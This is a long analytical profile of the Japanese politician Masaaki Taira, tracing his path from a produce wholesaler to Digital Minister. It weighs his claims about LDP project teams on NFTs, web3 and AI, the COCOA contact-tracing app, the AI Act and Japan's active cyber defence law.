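# Masaaki Taira: from Tokyo produce wholesaler to Japan's Digital Minister

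## Business, the Junior Chamber and the first years in parliament, to 2021

Masaaki Taira is a Japanese politician who has sat in the House of Representatives since 2005. He belongs to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. He is known mainly for his work on digital policy. From 2022 he led LDP groups that wrote proposals on blockchain services and artificial intelligence, and from October 2024 to October 2025 he was Digital Minister, heading the government's Digital Agency. IT policy became one of his ministerial duties in 2019, after he had run a fruit and vegetable wholesaler and spent fourteen years in parliament.

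The House of Representatives is the lower and more powerful house of Japan's parliament, the Diet. Each voter casts one ballot for a candidate in a single-member local district and another for a party, which fills further seats from a regional list according to its share of the vote. Candidates can stand in a district and on the list at the same time, so someone who loses the district can still win a seat from the list, as Taira did for one of his terms. Members of the Diet also fill two ranks of political office below the cabinet ministers, State Minister and, below that, Parliamentary Vice-Minister. Taira became a Parliamentary Vice-Minister in 2012 and a State Minister in 2014 and again in 2019.

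### A wholesaler and two failed banks

Taira was born in Tokyo on 21 February 1967, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *TAIRA Masaaki*. He graduated in law from Waseda University in March 1989, according to the Digital Agency's *TAIRA Masaaki*. He worked as a company employee before becoming the third president of his family's firm, a wholesaler at Ota Market in southern Tokyo, in November 1996.

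Taira took over the firm during Japan's banking crisis. He told student reporters in January 2021, for Gakusei Shinbun's *It's not about your academic background or career*, that two of the firm's main financial institutions went bankrupt. He had expected that small companies might fail, but not that a bank would, and he struggled to get financing. Politicians' comments at the time persuaded him that they did not understand the cash flow of small businesses, which he gives as one of his reasons for going into politics.

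That is a politician's account of his own motives, told more than twenty years later, and he does not name the banks. But he was already interested in small-business finance by his first term. The National Diet Library's *平, 将明* (2007), a catalogue record from that term, lists him as the author of a book on the subject.

### Debates between candidates

Taira also came to politics through the Tokyo Junior Chamber, part of an international network of young business leaders. According to Tokyo JC's *JCI Tokyo Message*, its members are aged 20 to 40 and work in the 23 wards of central Tokyo, and its regular events include public debates. In a later interview, Gakusei Shinbun's *Aim to be a "digital advanced nation"!!*, Taira said that he chaired the chamber's Ota ward committee in 2000, where he organised and moderated a first debate between election candidates. He said that in 2003, as president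 of the whole Tokyo chamber, he held debates in all 17 districts of the 23 wards.

Japanese election law made public debates between candidates an innovation. Hideaki Koike, a researcher who had helped run such debates in Hokkaido for two years, gives the history in *選挙における公開討論会の今日的意義* (小池, 2000), a paper on what they can add to elections. From 1949 the authorities staged official meetings at which all the candidates for a seat spoke in turn in one hall. Attendance at lower-house elections fell from 11.5% of the electorate in 1952 to 1.4% in 1972. Television offered an easier way to hear the candidates, and campaigns increasingly packed the halls with supporters who left after their own candidate had spoken. The Diet abolished the meetings in 1983. Voters were left with party broadcasts, official bulletins and loudspeaker vans repeating the candidates' names, since the law forbids door-to-door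 canvassing and closely restricts leaflets and street speeches.

The law also confines campaigning to a short official period and bars outsiders from holding speech meetings for candidates during it. Citizens' groups had two ways around this. Before the period began, they could invite prospective candidates to discuss policy, as long as nobody asked for votes. Once it began, the candidates could share a stage by combining the individual meetings the law allows each of them. Koike records both kinds of meeting in Hokkaido in the late 1990s. Taira says he used a method that the Lincoln Forum, a non-profit organisation, designed to stay within the election law.

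He also claims that he took the method nationwide and that the 2003 round made debates the norm across Japan. Part of this is doubtful. Koike traces the citizens' movement to a meeting of prospective candidates for mayor of Kyoto in February 1997, three years before the debate in Ota, and describes debates spreading throughout Hokkaido. The Japan Times (2000) reported that in Osaka Prefecture, 280 people had watched candidates for the prefecture's 9th district argue over whether more low earners should pay income tax. So the debates already had a name, a method and an audience in several regions before Taira became president of the Tokyo chamber.

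Taira can fairly claim that the 2003 debates covered all of central Tokyo, and the practice of holding them lasted there. Tokyo JC (2017) announced debates in 16 of the same 17 districts for that year's general election, and left out the last only because another group was holding one there. By then the format had changed to online debates without an audience, held during the official campaign. It is hard to say whether the 2003 round also changed practice elsewhere, because Taira gives no count of debates before and after it.

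### The 2005 candidacy and the electoral record

The debates mattered to Taira's own career because parties had also begun open recruitment, inviting applications for a candidacy instead of handing it to a retiring member's son or a former official. Taira says that opposition parties recruited women and younger outsiders this way, who showed their strength against long-serving members in debates and beat them, and that the ruling parties then copied the system in self-defence. In 2005 he applied to the LDP.

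Tokyo's 4th district, which covers much of Ota ward, had a vacancy. Its LDP member, Kazuyoshi Nakanishi, had resigned in March 2005 over a groping incident. Then came the "postal election". On 8 August the Diet rejected Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi's bill to reform the postal service. Koizumi dissolved the lower house and called a vote for 11 September, which turned a slight majority for the governing coalition into one of more than two-thirds, as Kaplan and Lincoln recount in *Interview with Edward Lincoln on Japan's parliamentary elections*. Taira took part in a public debate in the district and won with 46.7%. (The Digital Agency's career list puts his first election in August 2005, which is the month of the dissolution, not of the vote.)

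Open recruitment may well explain how a wholesaler with no family in politics got the nomination, but it is a weaker explanation for his victory because the LDP won almost everywhere that month.

| Election | Taira's votes | Share | Strongest rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 119,812 | 46.7% | 33.7% | Won the district |
| 2009 | 93,583 | 35.1% | 37.5% | Lost the district, kept a proportional seat |
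| 2012 | 96,810 | 39.4% | 18.3% | Regained the district |
| 2024 | 86,773 | 40.2% | 24.0% | Held the district |
| 2026 | 114,054 | 49.4% | 24.1% | Held the district |

In 2009, when the Democratic Party of Japan swept the LDP from power, Taira lost to its candidate by 6,484 votes. He won in 2012 mostly because the Democratic vote fell by more than half and new parties split the opposition. His own vote rose by only about 3,200 from 2009. He then won comfortably in 2014, 2017 and 2021, with between 50% and 52% of the vote each time.

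Taira's vote share fell to 40.2% in the 2024 election, held the month he joined the cabinet. He faced four opponents, two of them from parties that had not stood in the district in 2021. His share rose by 9.2 points in 2026, but the Japan Innovation Party, whose candidate had taken 14.9% in 2024, endorsed him this time instead of running its own candidate. The rise was smaller than that party's 2024 share, although Taira no longer had the endorsement of Komeito, the LDP's former coalition partner. The runner-up, Masae Ido, entered the Diet through a proportional seat.

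### Junior office and the tie with Ishiba

The LDP regained power in December 2012 under Shinzo Abe, and Taira became Parliamentary Vice-Minister at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries. In September 2014 he moved up to State Minister of the Cabinet Office, responsible for regional revitalisation (efforts to stop the decline of areas outside the big cities), National Strategic Special Zones (where the government relaxes national rules to try out reforms) and "Cool Japan" (the promotion of Japanese culture abroad). TEAMZ, which organises web3 conferences, also lists Okinawa policy in its biography of him and gives 2015 as the end of the appointment.

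His leaflet for the December 2014 election, *政策力＆実行力* (2014) (roughly, "the power to make policy and carry it out"), compares his 2012 promises with their results. Most of the results are the government's, including a revived economic council, new childcare places for about 191,000 children, and a change in the law to allow election campaigning on the internet. The only local one concerns his promise of an international trade-fair site on former airport land at Haneda, in his district. He reports that he and Ota ward had won designation as a special zone, a legal status that might help to develop the land but falls short of the promised site. The leaflet also promises to use My Number, the personal identification number due to start in 2016, to deliver public support more efficiently.

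The leaflet also pictures Taira beside Shigeru Ishiba, the minister in charge of regional revitalisation, whose deputy he was. Ishiba's plan from the following June, *地方創生の深化と新型交付金の創設について* (石破, 2015), shows what they were working on. It proposed a new grant for local projects that cut across divisions between ministries, such as partnerships between towns or between councils and companies, with numerical targets and regular review. The plan doesn't show how much Taira contributed to it. The two were working together nine years before Ishiba became prime minister and put Taira in the cabinet.

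In between, Taira chaired the lower house's standing committee on the environment from September 2016. The chair runs the committee's sittings and does not make government policy.

### The pandemic and the contact-tracing app

Taira returned to the Cabinet Office as State Minister in September 2019, this time for disaster management, administrative reform, IT and space. He likes to recall an evening in a pub on Tanegashima, the island from which Japan launches its rockets, when the head of the national space agency told him that politicians were the ones who should go to space. Within months, his IT responsibilities became more serious.

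On 6 April 2020 the government set up a "Tech Team" to bring companies and volunteer engineers into the response to COVID-19. The minister handling the pandemic led it, and Taira was its secretary-general. Its best-known product was COCOA, a smartphone app that used Bluetooth to warn people who had been near someone who later tested positive. The most useful account of the app is the government's own post-mortem, the Digital Agency's *新型コロナウイルス接触確認アプリ（COCOA）の取組に関する総括報告書* (2023).

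The team first backed private efforts, including an app by Code for Japan, a civic technology group. Apple and Google then announced a shared system for such apps, which allowed only one app per country, under a public health authority. On 8 May a State Minister of the Cabinet Office, a title that three members of the team held, presented a new plan, which the team adopted. The app would use the Apple and Google system, would not identify infected people, and would connect to the national database of cases. The Tech Team would write the specification, and the health ministry would build and run the app. The specification was released on 26 May and the app on 19 June.

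The rush to build the app caused problems. In February 2021 the health ministry disclosed that the app had been failing to deliver warnings on Android phones. The reviewers blamed poor testing and the ministry's shortage of people who understood software. At the start, one manager and one person on loan from a company had handled the project alongside other work. Engineers outside government had already pointed out the fault on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, but the ministry had no system for monitoring such reports.

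Taira had left office in September 2020, and his team had been responsible for planning the app, not for building or testing it. The reviewers criticised the planning too. Technologists dominated the Tech Team, specialists in infectious disease had little part in the decision, and nobody properly worked out how the app would fit with the tracing that public health centres were already doing. As secretary-general, Taira shares responsibility for that. Still, people used the app, which had about 41.3 million downloads and 3.7 million registered infections by November 2022.

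### Four proposals and the Digital Agency

Taira says that as State Minister he made four proposals for digitising Japan: promote the My Number identity card, make cloud computing the default for government systems, standardise rules, and create a government office to direct digital policy. He told Gakusei Shinbun that he had since put them into effect.

The government later did much of this. The Digital Agency opened on 1 September 2021 as the "command post" of the digital society, according to its *「デジタル社会の実現に向けた重点計画」紹介資料* (2024), a guide to the national digital plan. An earlier edition of that plan, *デジタル社会の実現に向けた重点計画（概要）* (2022), includes the cloud-by-default principle and wider use of the My Number card. "Standardised rules" is harder to match to a policy because Taira does not say which rules he meant. The nearest items are regulatory reform, which the 2022 plan treats as a condition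 of digitisation, and the agency's task of standardising local governments' computer systems.

These proposals may not have originated with him. The drive for the card began before he took the job. A handout for a campaigners' meeting, *「マイナンバー制度及び国と地方のデジタル基盤の抜本的な改善に向けて」検討資料* (2021), traces it to February 2019, when the chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, ordered measures to spread the card. By that June, ministers had agreed to let the card serve as a health insurance card and wanted most residents to have one by the 2022 fiscal year. The idea of a digital agency also had a longer history inside the party. The Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023) counts it among the achievements of a series of policy papers that a party committee had published every year since 2010.

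The pandemic made digital reform more urgent. In July 2020, with Taira still in office, the cabinet admitted that public systems were fragmented and hard to use, and promised to overhaul My Number. Suga became prime minister that September and made a new agency one of his main policies, with Takuya Hirai as the minister who built it. The failure of the COCOA app became part of the argument for the agency. Hirai said in February 2021 that it would inform the agency's design, and that the agency would itself develop systems of national urgency. By then Taira chaired the LDP division that covered digital reform. Such divisions examine government bills before they go to the Diet, so he had a hand in the agency's creation from the party side as well. He seems to have been a well-placed advocate among several, more than the originator of the plan.

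The agency opened with about 600 staff, including about 130 from the private sector. Its engineers were already rewriting part of COCOA and released the new version in April 2022.

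## The LDP project teams on NFTs, web3 and AI, 2022–2024

Taira held no government post when the Digital Agency opened in September 2021. For the next three years he worked on digital policy inside the LDP, mostly by chairing project teams.

### How a party paper becomes policy

An LDP project team is a small group of Diet members who question officials, companies and academics about one subject and write proposals for the government. The proposals are not binding, but they matter because the LDP usually governs, so the ministers who receive them tend to be party colleagues.

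Taira's teams on NFTs, web3 and AI belonged to the LDP's Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society, led by 2023 by Takuya Hirai, the former minister who had built the Digital Agency. The party's Policy Research Council also approves teams' proposals. On 19 May 2026 it approved those of a team on AI and finance with Taira as deputy chair, according to *Policy Recommendations from Project Team on Next-Generation AI and On-Chain Finance Vision*, on Taira's website.

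Taira described the teams' policy calendar to investors and startups in Tokyo on 26 April 2026, according to PR Times' *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026), a machine-made English summary of the organiser's press release. He said people should propose policy ideas in February and March. The teams finish their papers by late April, before the Golden Week holidays. The party combines them into a growth strategy around the end of May, and the government publishes its own two or three weeks later. Because anyone can read the result by June, he advised investors to follow the team papers in April and May.

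He also made a bigger claim: "When I create a PT [project team], it almost becomes national policy." The quotation comes from a press release and has been through machine processing, so the wording may not be exact. As evidence he listed teams on web3 (2022), generative AI (2023), cybersecurity and fusion energy (2024) and AI in finance (2026). He also chaired the fusion team, whose subject was outside digital policy. Enough time has passed to test his claim against the NFT and AI papers.

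### The NFT white paper and the token tax

Taira became chair of the NFT team on 26 January 2022. NFTs are unique digital tokens recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. People use them to trade things such as digital art and game items. Enthusiasts saw them as the start of "web3", in which users would own and exchange digital assets without depending on the big platforms.

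The team published its white paper nine weeks later, on 30 March. TEAMZ describes it as written "without bureaucratic intervention". In the summary, the LDP's *NFTホワイトペーパー（案）* (2022), the team warned that, as things stood, Japan would certainly miss the great opportunity of web3. It put the NFT market at more than ¥4.7 trillion, over 100 times its size a year earlier, and argued that anime and games gave Japan plenty to sell. It then covered 24 issues, from a national strategy to consumer protection.

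In the full white paper, the team asked the government to clarify when an NFT business counts as gambling, whether identical-looking NFTs issued in large numbers count as crypto-assets, and on what legal basis banks could enter the NFT business.

The clearest result was on tax. Companies had to value their crypto-assets at the market price at the end of each year and pay tax on any gain, even on assets they had not sold. A startup that created 100 million tokens, sold 10 million and kept the rest could face tax on a paper profit of ¥900 million at a market price of ¥10.

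The proposal closely followed Taira's calendar. On 26 April 2022 the party's digital headquarters published its umbrella paper for the year, *デジタル・ニッポン 2022*. The cabinet adopted its annual basic policy on 7 June. The economy ministry then cited that policy in its tax reform request, which asked to exempt tokens that the issuing company keeps. The exemption took effect in April 2023. A year later the government extended it to tokens issued by others, as long as the holder does not keep them for short-term trading.

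TEAMZ credits Taira with leading the party's discussion of both changes, but the industry also wanted them. In August 2022 the exchanges' self-regulatory body, JVCEA, and the business association JCBA asked that year-end taxation apply only to short-term holdings, or at least exclude a company's own tokens. They cited the NFT white paper and the cabinet's policy to support their request.

The economy ministry also worked on web3. *Web3.0事業環境整備の考え方* (2022), its discussion paper on conditions for web3 business, traces this work to a May 2022 meeting of the ministry's advisory council. The ministry set up a web3 office that July and consulted about 100 specialists. All this came after the party's paper, so the team probably helped put web3 on the national agenda. The ministry and the industry then did much of the detailed work.

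### Promotion after the crash

The white paper came out just after the crypto market peaked. In figures prepared for a Digital Agency study group, Deloitte (2022) found that the total value of crypto-assets rose 5.5-fold in the year to November 2021, then fell to 38% of that peak by the end of October 2022. This fall and the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 gave good evidence to anyone who thought the party was promoting speculation.

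The team, by then renamed the web3 team, replied in December 2022 with the LDP's *web3 政策に関する中間提言* (2022), a set of interim proposals. The team admitted that falling prices and badly run companies would put off investors and ordinary users, but argued that earlier technologies had also gone through crashes and fraud before they matured. In a shorter version of the proposals, it added that the failures had done limited damage in Japan, which had been early to register exchanges and protect customers' assets.

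The argument from history is weak, because many technologies crash and never recover. The argument about customer protection is better, but it supports strict regulation. JVCEA and JCBA (2025) attribute the industry's failure to grow partly to the rules Japan tightened after thefts from exchanges.

The December proposals were more specific than the NFT paper. KPMG's *2022年末に相次いだWeb3.0推進に係る報告書* (2023), a survey of that month's web3 reports, lists them. The team wanted companies that issue tokens to be able to get their accounts audited, and JVCEA to improve its screening of new tokens. It proposed a special law for decentralised autonomous organisations (groups run through software and members' votes) that are set up as limited liability companies. It also wanted a review of income tax on individuals' crypto-assets.

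In April 2023 the LDP's *web3ホワイトペーパー要旨* (2023), the summary of the team's next white paper, reported that ministries had set up web3 teams and that the government had solved the token tax problem "in part". That was a fair description. Industry bodies had asked in 2022 for a flat 20% tax on individuals' crypto gains, and in July 2025 JVCEA and JCBA were still complaining that the tax system lagged behind other countries' and had not been fundamentally fixed.

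### The AI team and its first white paper

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Taira told Gakusei Shinbun that the party set up its AI team in January 2023. The law firm Atsumi & Sakai also gives that date in *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024).

As with NFTs, the team worked quickly. It had released a draft white paper by 30 March 2023, with recommendations from a working group that included the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe, according to his notice *AI White Paper* (2023). On 9 May the AI and web3 teams, both under Taira, presented their papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, according to a party news item copied in nishio's *AI web3 White Paper* (2023).

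Taira says the team found that Japan needed more chips for training AI models, more data centres, a home-grown language model that was good at Japanese, datasets to counter bias in foreign models, and better opportunities for people to learn about AI. The team called for a new national strategy with a central body to direct it, and for the government to consider legal regulation.

A year later, in its second white paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the team called the first one the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI and said that most of its proposals had been carried out. Its examples included the government's AI Strategy Council, public spending on computing power and the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on rules for advanced AI.

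The team can reasonably claim some credit for the council. But the Cabinet Office briefed the team about it on 11 May 2023, two days after Kishida received the white paper, so officials must already have been planning it. They could have taken the idea from the March draft or come up with it themselves.

The council and the team also drew on some of the same people. The council's first paper, *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), lists eight members. The chair, the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, later spoke to Taira's team twice. Another member, Shinichi Yamaguchi, briefed the team on disinformation, and a third, the lawyer Atsushi Okada, helped write its draft AI law. Because of this overlap, similar proposals from the two bodies are weak evidence of which influenced the other.

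The claim is weakest for the Hiroshima process. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and Kishida proposed the process at the May summit. The team may have encouraged him, but the G7 governments had to negotiate and agree on the result. Their leaders endorsed the work that October in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023).

### Whom the team heard

The second white paper lists 33 meetings between April 2023 and March 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at the first, on 10 April 2023. The draft of the first white paper had appeared eleven days earlier, so the meeting cannot have shaped it. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia came in December. In March 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned about its dangers, spoke about government policy on advanced AI.

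Most of the other speakers came from ministries, universities, local governments and companies that make or use AI. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Japanese banks and insurers took part. The list includes no association of artists, writers or publishers.

That omission matters because creators object that developers copy their work to train models without permission or payment, and that the models then compete with them. Japanese copyright law generally allows copying for data analysis, including AI training, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright holder. Taira told Gakusei Shinbun that intellectual property needs protection, but defended Japan's policy of acting when a model's output infringes copyright rather than restricting training. He sees this as one reason Japan is "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

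The team took a similar line in its 2024 white paper. It welcomed the government's decision to keep the existing law and explain it better, and hoped that contracts and technology would help creators get paid. This is only a partial answer. Copyright does not protect style, so an illustrator whose style a model imitates may find no infringing output to complain about. A developer also has less reason to sign a contract for work that the law already lets it copy.

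### AISI and the second white paper

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), the public body that evaluates the safety of AI systems, is probably the team's best-known success. The team issued emergency proposals in December 2023. The government set up the institute in February 2024 under Sanae Takaichi, then the minister responsible and later prime minister. In his 2026 speech, Taira said AISI began as a proposal from an LDP team.

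The idea of an AI safety institute came from abroad. As the team noted in its white paper, Britain and the United States had announced theirs around the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The team described Japan's as the third in the world and the first in Asia. The team may well have helped Japan move so fast, but another government with close ties to Britain and the United States might have moved as fast without such a team.

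With the institute now set up, the team asked the government in April 2024 for the money and specialist staff to "breathe life" into it. The team wanted AISI to develop safety tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), study outside audits and build a network with its foreign counterparts.

In its second white paper, dated 11 April 2024, the project team set the goal of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. It asked ministries to write rules for using AI with confidential information and to supply public data to developers. It also wanted the government to expand ABCI, a public computing service for AI, and to design the successor to the Fugaku supercomputer to run AI as well as simulations. Finally, the team wanted public research institutes to be able to pay for cloud computing across several budget years, since the technology changes too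 quickly for fixed plans.

### A draft law for the most powerful models

The second white paper also went further on regulation. The team still wanted companies to manage most risks voluntarily under government guidelines, but it now called for a minimum of binding law for models with extremely large risks.

The idea came from a working group of four lawyers and a law professor, who presented their draft to the team on 16 February 2024. The day before, Reuters had relayed a Nikkei report that the party would seek an AI law that year with penalties for developers such as OpenAI (*Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*).

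Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024) used two scenarios in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* to argue that voluntary guidelines may work well in normal times but give Japan little leverage in a crisis. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers its AI model in Japan, and the government cannot find out how it works, what data it learned from or how secure it is. In the second, something goes wrong with an American or European model, and the company deals first with the authorities that have legal power over it, while Japan waits for information and the harm spreads.

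Under their draft, the government would designate developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) above a certain size or with certain purposes. These developers would have seven duties:

- test models in especially risky areas, both internally and with outsiders
- share information about risks with the government and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
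- let third parties find and report weaknesses
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- support research on the risks of AI to society

These came from eight voluntary commitments that American companies had made to the White House in 2023. Only a promise to build AI that helps solve society's greatest problems was left out.

The law would set the duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as AISI. The government would publish its assessments, could demand corrections, and could inspect a company after an incident or a breach. Violations could bring fines or criminal penalties.

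The draft tried to address the usual objection to regulation, that fixed rules fall behind the technology and discourage companies from building it. Industry would keep the standards up to date, and Atsumi & Sakai note that the draft was not intended to cover small models or startups. Unlike the EU's rules, it would not ban particular uses of AI.

Those who wanted stricter rules had reason to be disappointed, because the duties would not apply to most developers or to companies that only use AI. The proposal also left difficult questions open, including how large a model had to be to be covered, whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan, and how high the fines should go. Stricter rules had public support. In a KPMG survey that the Cabinet Office later quoted in its summary of the AI bill, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13%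 thought current rules made it safe to use.

The government considered the issue but did not adopt the draft's main proposal. In May 2024 the AI Strategy Council discussed rules for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, and a study group under it began work that July. After hearing from 15 researchers, companies and others, the group recommended in its interim report that the state issue guidance, gather information and advise companies, and that the companies cooperate. The AI Act of 2025 followed this softer approach and has no penalties.

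The LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) nevertheless counts the Act as the "comprehensive legal framework" the party had proposed. The Act lets the government ask companies for information, which addresses the main worry behind the two scenarios, but the party did not get binding duties for the most powerful developers. Taira joined the cabinet in October 2024, three months after the study group had started work.

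## Digital Minister in the Ishiba cabinet, October 2024 to October 2025

Shigeru Ishiba became prime minister on 1 October 2024 and made Taira, who had been his deputy a decade earlier, Digital Minister. It was Taira's first cabinet post. The Prime Minister's Office also lists him as responsible for administrative reform, regulatory reform, the civil service system and cybersecurity.

Only the first of these jobs gave him a large organisation to run, the Digital Agency. The two reform posts let him press other ministries to change outdated rules and procedures, and the civil service post covered the rules for employing officials. In November, after the general election, Ishiba added digital administrative and fiscal reform to his duties, which meant using technology to improve public services such as schools, health care and transport. This made Taira vice-chair of a council under Ishiba,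 whose members included the ministers for finance, health, education and transport, according to the minutes of its meeting on 12 November 2024. Taira could put proposals to these ministers at the council, but they still controlled their own ministries.

Taira set out Ishiba's instructions to him at his first press conference as minister, according to the Digital Agency's *平大臣就任記者会見(令和6年10月2日)* (2024). He was to break down barriers between ministries, spread the benefits of digitisation to everyone and make Japan more competitive in AI. He was also to lead on "data free flow with trust", Japan's proposal for letting data cross borders while protecting privacy and security. Reporters also asked about active cyber defence, which became the subject of the main legislation of his term.

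### An inherited cyber defence plan

Active cyber defence means finding and disabling the source of a cyberattack before it does serious damage. The government decided to introduce it in December 2022, but it requires monitoring internet traffic in peacetime, and Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications. In April 2024 the government gave up on presenting a bill in that Diet session, according to Jiji Press (2024). One official admitted that officials had built their case while avoiding a direct debate about secrecy. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks whether bills are constitutional, told them to have that debate. Meanwhile, the LDP's digital headquarters, which included Taira's project teams, was pressing for a law to be passed quickly.

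An expert panel started work that June, and Taira's predecessor, Taro Kono, attended its August meeting. Taira was minister by the last meeting, on 29 November, when the panel completed its recommendations in 37 minutes. He therefore inherited most of the design and had to get it through the Diet. The cabinet approved two linked bills on 7 February 2025.

### How the law works

The fullest description is the National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). The state may analyse traffic that enters Japan, leaves it, or passes through it between two foreign countries, but not traffic between two points inside Japan. Transit traffic matters because most communications across the Pacific go through cables that connect in Japan.

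The government can obtain this data in two ways. An infrastructure company can agree to share its traffic and receive an analysis of the threats it faces. Without an agreement, the government needs approval from an independent commission. The government must have grounds to suspect that the traffic is connected with an attack, and must show that other methods would be extremely difficult.

Software then filters the data before any official sees it, keeping technical details that seem relevant to an attack, such as IP addresses, times and commands sent to a machine, and deleting everything else at once. Officials may not analyse content, which includes attachments, internet calls, and the text and subject lines of emails. Email addresses do not count as content, but officials must process them so that they no longer identify anyone.

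Attackers usually work through chains of hijacked computers, mostly abroad. Police traced 99.4% of the attack traffic they observed in 2024 to foreign addresses. If such a computer threatens serious harm to people or property and the need is urgent, designated police officers may order its administrator to act. They may also log in remotely and stop or delete the attacker's program. When the computer may be abroad, only officers of the National Police Agency can do this, and they must first consult the foreign minister.

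The prime minister can also order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to join the police against a highly organised attack from abroad if the forces have technology or information that is indispensable to the response. The government accepts that entering a foreign server might infringe another country's sovereignty. It would rely on legal doctrines such as necessity, which can excuse an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The cybersecurity minister coordinates these operations, but the police chief and the defence minister are responsible for carrying them out.

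The rules also cover companies, and at the end of July 2025 they applied to 257 operators in 15 sectors, including electricity, railways, telecoms and finance. These operators must tell the government which products they use in important systems, and must report breaches and warning signs. An operator that ignores an order to comply faces a fine of up to ¥2 million. These duties took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Miyake.

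Many large companies fall outside those sectors. After a ransomware attack on the brewer Asahi, Taira said such companies could still join a council through which the government shares information about hackers, according to the Digital Agency's *平大臣記者会見(令和7年10月10日)* (2025). Joining is voluntary, so the council does not give the government the early reports it can demand from a power company.

A new commission oversees the system. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other members with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The commission approves data collection and inspects how officials handle the data. It must also approve each disabling operation in advance, but if there is no time, the police or military notify it afterwards. An official who leaks a database of communications data can go to prison for up to four years.

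### The secrecy of communications

The lawyer Yuichi Kaido (2025) called the proposal a "constant internet surveillance bill" at a meeting of citizens and Diet members that February. He questioned whether the commission could protect privacy. He also argued against trusting the police with these powers, citing the Ohkawara Kakohki case, in which security police pursued executives of a machinery maker on false charges.

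In committee on 26 March, the Communist member Tetsuya Shiokawa objected that the government could obtain people's data without their consent, according to *Cyber defense bill allows collection and use of private information without consent* (2025) in Japan Press Weekly, a Communist Party publication. His objection is strong even for the voluntary agreements, because a company that signs one consents for itself, but the traffic it shares includes messages from customers who haven't been asked.

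The government, with Taira as the minister in charge, defended the system by saying that it would leave out the content of messages and that an independent body would monitor it. This addresses the fear of officials reading private emails, but it responds less well to Shiokawa, because records of who contacted whom, and when, can reveal a great deal without any content. The automatic filter reduces this risk, but people outside government have to trust the commission to check that it works.

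Opposition parties also feared that police would use the data in criminal investigations. Even parties that supported the bill added a resolution demanding that the government use the law only for cyber defence, according to Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks*. Such resolutions are not legally binding.

The lower house made three changes to the main bill. It added an article forbidding undue restrictions on the secrecy of communications and other constitutional rights. It specified what the commission must report to the Diet, including how many approvals officials requested and how many the commission granted. It also required the government to review the system about three years after the data provisions take effect. The ruling coalition had lost its lower-house majority in October 2024 and needed opposition votes, so it had good reason to accept changes.

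The reporting requirement is probably the most useful of the three, because it will show whether the commission ever refuses a request. None of them gave individuals a right to consent.

The lower house passed the cyber defense bills on 8 April and the upper house on 16 May, after a total of 39 hours and 20 minutes of debate. Only the Communists and Reiwa, a small left-wing party, opposed them in the final vote, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Cyber defense bill becomes law, allowing gov't to collect information without consent* (2025).

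The law also provided for a dedicated minister, and Taira became the first in July 2025, adding the title Minister of State for Cybersecurity, according to the Digital Agency. The government had until November 2027 to put the rules on communications data into effect, so he left office before anyone could judge how well the safeguards worked.

### The AI Act and Taira's approach to regulation

The Diet passed the AI Act the same month. The Act set up an AI Strategy Headquarters in the cabinet and required the government to write a basic plan for AI. On 31 January, Ishiba had told a parliamentary committee that the coming bill should make AI as useful as possible while minimising its dangers, according to Japan Today's *Japan to outline steps for AI development, use amid DeepSeek rise*.

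Companies must cooperate with government policy, but the Act gives them no detailed safety duties and sets no penalties. Under Article 16, the government can study cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, consider how to respond, and then give companies guidance and advice. It cannot use the Act to order a model off the market.

Minoru Kiuchi, not Taira, was the minister responsible for the Act. The Express Tribune's *Japanese government urges OpenAI to prevent copyright violations in Sora 2* (2025) describes Kiuchi as minister for intellectual property and AI strategy. Taira influenced the Act mainly through his earlier party work, though the party's 2024 draft had proposed binding duties for the most powerful developers. As Digital Minister, he was responsible for the government's own use of AI.

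While in office, Taira defended the government's approach to AI in an interview with Gakusei Shinbun. He said that Europe emphasised regulation, while large American companies had offered to share information about AI's risks. He said Japan would apply its existing laws, exchange information with the big developers about high-risk areas and handle the rest through guidelines. He also saw AI as essential because Japan was short of workers, and was working on rules for cybersecurity and data use that he thought would attract foreign investment.

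This approach lets the government respond to new technology without waiting for a new law. But it depends on companies sharing what they know, even when that is embarrassing or expensive. The lawyers who worked on the 2024 draft had worried that companies would not.

### DeepSeek and Sora 2

Two foreign products tested the approach. The first was the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which became popular worldwide in January 2025. In a lecture in Okinawa on 1 February, Taira said the issue was whether it properly protected personal information. He advised public officials to avoid it, or at least be careful, until this was clear, and planned to alert ministries through the government's cybersecurity centre. The Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning* reported his remarks, citing the broadcaster NHK.

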